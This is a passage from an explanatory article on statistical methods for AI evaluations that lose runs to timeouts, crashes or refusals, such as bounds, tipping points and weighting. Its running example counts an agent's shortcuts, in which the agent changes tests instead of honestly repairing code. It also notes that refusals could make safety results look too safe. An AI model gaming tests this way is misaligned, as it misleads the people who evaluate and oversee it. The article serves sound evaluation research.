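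At high effort in the shortcut example, the evaluation recorded 190 shortcuts and lost 330 of 1,000 runs, so the true share of shortcuts lies between 19% and 52%. At low effort, where no runs were lost, the share is 20%. High effort could therefore have reduced the share by one percentage point or increased it by 32, and the data do not determine the sign of the effect.

More runs would narrow the range only slightly. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Allowing for chance widens the range to about 17% to 55% with 1,000 attempted runs, and would widen it to about 18% to 53% with 10,000. The range would stay at least 33 points wide unless the evaluation lost a smaller share of its runs.

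Bounds can also expose a problem that the chi-squared test misses. In the equal-rates example, the share of shortcuts is between 10% and 30% under the first setting and between 20% and 40% under the second. The two ranges overlap, so the lost runs could account for the entire recorded difference.

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason. They are even wider in studies of cause and effect, because each person receives only one of the two treatments and the outcome under the other is always missing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect is 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero.

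An evaluation can do better because it can run every item under both settings. The range for a difference is then only as wide as the sum of the two lost shares. Small losses can still matter when the effect is small. For a model with GYROval's average losses in English and Russian, the range for the difference between languages would be 3.9 points wide, which is wider than the average shifts of 2.9 and 3.6 points that Didenko and colleagues found on their two scales. Most of their models lost fewer responses than average, so the ranges for those models would be narrower.

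In reply to the objection, Manski argues that a precise figure based on an unsupported assumption is not credible. He calls reporting such figures "incredible certitude". A wide range may also be enough to make a decision. A company that would accept shortcuts in up to 60% of high-effort runs can decide from the range of 19% to 52%, but one with a limit of 25% needs more information.

The same method applies to E, the average product of two outcomes of ±1. Each lost pair could contribute anything from −1 to +1, so the average over all attempted runs lies within

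R × E(recorded) ± (1 − R).

If 90% of the runs are recorded and their correlation E is 0.8, the true value of E is between 0.62 and 0.82. The CHSH value S combines four such correlations. If the recorded rate R is the same for each pair of settings, S over all runs lies within R × S(recorded) ± 4(1 − R). A recorded S of 2.5 with 95% of runs recorded gives a range of 2.18 to 2.58, which is entirely above 2. With 90% recorded, the range is 1.85 to 2.65. The lower end exceeds 2 only if the recorded S is above 6/R − 4, which is also the limit for the coincidence loophole.

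### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Between the worst case and the assumption that lost runs resemble recorded ones, there are many intermediate assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one kind, bounded variation, which limits how far the average of the missing outcomes can be from the average of the recorded ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the high-effort runs, this could look as follows:

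| Assumption | Possible share of shortcuts at high effort |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% to 52.0% |
| The 35 crashes were unrelated to the agent's behaviour | 19.7% to 50.3% |
| In addition, the share among other lost runs is within 10 points of the recorded share | 25.3% to 31.4% |
| All lost runs resemble the recorded ones | 28.4% |

The true share in this example is 20%. The first two ranges contain it, but the third range and the single figure in the last row are both above it. An evaluator who accepted the ten-point limit would wrongly conclude that high effort increases shortcuts. Only 3% of the lost runs contained a shortcut, 25 points below the recorded share. Laying out the steps shows readers that the conclusion depends on the ten-point limit, which they can then question.

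Another option is to limit how much the recorded rate can vary between kinds of run. Orsucci and colleagues show that if every kind's recorded rate is at most a fraction ε below the highest rate, the recorded probability of any outcome is wrong by at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 5%, that is 5.3 percentage points. This limit can be much larger than the actual error. In the shortcut example, recorded rates of 95% and 60% give an ε of about 37% and a limit of 58 points, but the actual error is 8.4 points. The researchers suspect that the limit could be lowered.

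### How unequal the losses would have to be

A tipping-point analysis calculates what losses would account for the whole result. In the shortcut example, the recorded odds ratio is 1.58, so if effort had no effect, the loss factor would also have to be 1.58. No low-effort runs were lost, so high-effort runs with a shortcut would have to be 1.58 times as likely to be recorded as those without. Since 670 of the 1,000 high-effort runs were recorded, the recording rates would have to be 95% with a shortcut and 60% without.

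The evaluator can then judge whether such a gap is plausible. It is plausible here, because the table of causes shows 260 timeouts and an honest repair may well take longer than changing the tests. Without the table, a reader would have no reason to suspect the gap.

The difference between the effort levels would lose significance at the usual 5% level well before it disappeared. This would happen if 46 or fewer of the 330 lost runs contained a shortcut, a rate of about 14%, compared with 28.4% in the recorded runs.

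Sometimes there is no tipping point. Suppose the evaluation had lost only 50 high-effort runs and recorded 270 shortcuts among the other 950 (again 28.4%). Even if none of the lost runs contained a shortcut, the share would be 27%, still well above the 20% at low effort, so the lost runs could explain at most part of the difference.

In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) point to a method by Cinelli and Hazlett for regression analyses. The method calculates how strongly an unrecorded variable would have to be related to both the losses and the outcome to remove an effect. The analyst can compare that strength with the strength of variables in the log. If an unrecorded variable would have to matter five times as much as task difficulty, the result is fairly secure.

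### Weighting the recorded runs

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for underrepresented kinds of run. It weights each recorded run by one divided by the fraction of runs of its kind that were recorded. For the earlier benchmark, suppose an evaluator tries 100 easy and 100 hard questions at high effort and records 90% of the easy runs and 30% of the hard ones. Each recorded easy run then gets a weight of about 1.11, and each recorded hard run gets a weight of about 3.33.

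| Questions | Attempted | Recorded | Recorded and correct | Weight | Correct after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 72 | 1/0.9 | 80 |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 12 | 1/0.3 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 84 | | 120 |

The unweighted accuracy is 84/120, or 70%. After weighting, it is 120/200, or 60%, the correct value. With only two types of question, averaging their accuracies is a simpler way to get the same answer. Weighting is more useful when the recorded rate depends on many things, such as prompt length, topic and provider. In that case, the evaluator fits a statistical model to the log to estimate the recorded rate for each run.

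The correction makes the result less precise. One additional correct answer to a hard question raises the estimate by 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for an easy one. If only 1% of some kind of run were recorded, each recorded run would stand for 100 attempts, and a few lucky answers could decide the result. Weighting can't correct for a kind of run that was never recorded, such as the 38 cases in GYROval where a model gave no usable answer to a dilemma.

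### Combining weights with predictions

Instead of weighting, an evaluator can predict the missing outcomes from the recorded ones. Doubly robust estimation does both. For each attempted run, let m be the predicted outcome, π the estimated recorded rate and y the actual outcome. The estimate is the average of

m + (y − m)/π

for recorded runs and of m alone for lost ones. The prediction covers every run, and the weighted errors of the recorded runs correct it. The estimate is right if either the predictions or the recorded rates are right, as the benchmark shows:

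| Predicted accuracy | Estimated recorded rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all questions (wrong) | 90% easy, 30% hard (right) | 60% |
| 80% easy, 40% hard (right) | 60% for all questions (wrong) | 60% |
| 70% for all questions (wrong) | 60% for all questions (wrong) | 70% |

In the first row, the predictions are too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones. The weighted errors add 10 correct answers for the easy questions and subtract 30 for the hard ones, which brings the predicted total down from 140 to 120. In the second row, the predictions have no average error, so the weights do not matter. When the predictions and weights are both approximately right, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is very small when both errors are small.

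Zeng and colleagues studied this method for human ratings of AI conversations, which are often missing because users skip them. They used OpenAssistant, a public collection with 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations, and estimated average ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They deliberately removed some of the ratings so they could compare each estimate with the true average. The probability of removal depended on the message's content, its language and whether the user or the assistant had written it.

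Using only the remaining ratings gave biased averages, and the confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates came closer. For humour, however, the interval included the true average only when the researchers allowed for the similarity of messages within a conversation instead of treating them as independent. Repeated runs of one item in an evaluation need the same adjustment.

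The researchers also extended the method to losses that depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. When an agent stops halfway, the transcript before the failure could help predict both the loss and the outcome. Since a full transcript is too long and varied for most statistical models, Zeng and colleagues suggest a fixed-length summary, such as a numerical representation of the latest messages.

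### Why refusals can defeat both methods

Weighting and doubly robust estimation both require that data be missing at random given the logged variables, and that every kind of run have some chance of being recorded. The OpenAssistant experiment met the first condition by design, because the researchers removed ratings based on variables they then used in the correction. It therefore shows that the method works when that condition holds, but does not show that real missing ratings meet it.

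Refusals can easily violate this condition. In the earlier example of a model that would have said "no" whenever it refused, the log shows the same prompt and setting for every run, so all the answers get the same weight. Both methods then give 50% "yes" instead of the correct 30%, just as retrying does. A model may also refuse when it is about to write something harmful, which would make the corrected results look too safe.

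Refusals can also violate the second condition. In the audit by Kashif and colleagues, Llama refused 58 of the 60 North Korean prompts about practical decisions. With the usual weights, each of the two remaining responses would count as 30, and we could not tell from the data whether those two are typical. The two-channel audit avoids this problem by reporting refusals as a separate result.

For timeouts, an evaluator can often do better than a statistical correction by picking some of the lost runs at random, letting them continue beyond the limit, and using their outcomes to represent the rest. Suppose 66 of the 330 lost high-effort runs continue to the end and two of them contain a shortcut. The estimated number of lost runs with a shortcut is then 10, and the overall share is 20%. Allowing for chance in this small sample gives a range of about 19% to 22% for the 1,000 attempted runs,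 compared with 19% to 52% if no lost runs are continued. The runs must continue from the point where they stopped, because restarting them would produce new attempts, which need not resemble the ones that timed out.

### A sensitivity analysis in practice

Didenko and colleagues checked whether their treatment of unusable responses affected their main finding, which concerns whether models keep the same ranking when the topic, role, language or randomness of the output changes. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and close to 0 if many rankings have nothing in common.

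One variant of the analysis replaced unusable responses with the most common answer to the same dilemma instead of excluding them. This affected 1,518 English responses, or 1.02% of the total, and changed no value of W by more than 0.0051. The other variants, 48 in all, also made little difference. For instance, agreement between rankings across roles stayed between 0.716 and 0.741 on one value scale and between 0.504 and 0.514 on the other.

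These checks support the finding that the rankings are stable, but they cover only part of the missing data. Of the 2,658 unusable English responses, 1,140 (43%) came from the 38 cases without any usable answer, where the losses were most concentrated. That leaves exactly 1,518, so the alternative analysis seems to have left those 38 cases empty, since they have no most common answer to fill in.

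Worst-case bounds would account for the missing answers. YandexGPT chose the second option in about 67% of its usable answers, but has no score on 11 of the 225 dilemmas. Depending on those 11, its true figure could be from 63% to 68%. That range includes DeepSeek v3.2 at 66% and T-Lite at 67%, so the order of these three models is uncertain. The overall agreement between rankings would probably change little, because 16 of the 20 models have usable answers to every dilemma.

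### Which methods are worth the cost

Logs and the table of causes take very little work if the evaluator sets them up in advance, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later. The chi-squared test takes just as little, and it is most useful before anyone has seen the outcomes, because nobody is then tempted to excuse a mismatch when the result looks right.

Worst-case bounds take only a few lines of arithmetic and should come before any correction, because they can make it unnecessary. If a behaviour has recorded rates of 30% and 20% in two settings and each setting lost 4% of its runs, the worst case is 28.8% against 23.2%, so the order holds. If each lost 10%, the worst case is 27% against 28%, and the order is uncertain. A tipping-point analysis is then worth adding, particularly if the log records why runs were lost.

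Weighting is worthwhile when the log contains good predictors of both the losses and the outcomes, and a reasonable share of every important kind of run was recorded. Doubly robust estimation takes more work because it needs two statistical models and enough data to fit them. For a few hundred runs with two or three types of item, averaging by type is easier to explain and may work just as well. Neither weighting nor doubly robust estimation suits refusals that probably depend on what the model would have said.

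Preventing lost runs can be easier than analysing them. Infrastructure errors fell when Anthropic removed the resource limits on Terminal-Bench. That drop would narrow the worst-case range for a success rate by 5.3 points, without any assumption about the lost runs. Because extra resources can also change how agents work, the evaluator would have to apply the new limits to every setting and report them as part of the test.
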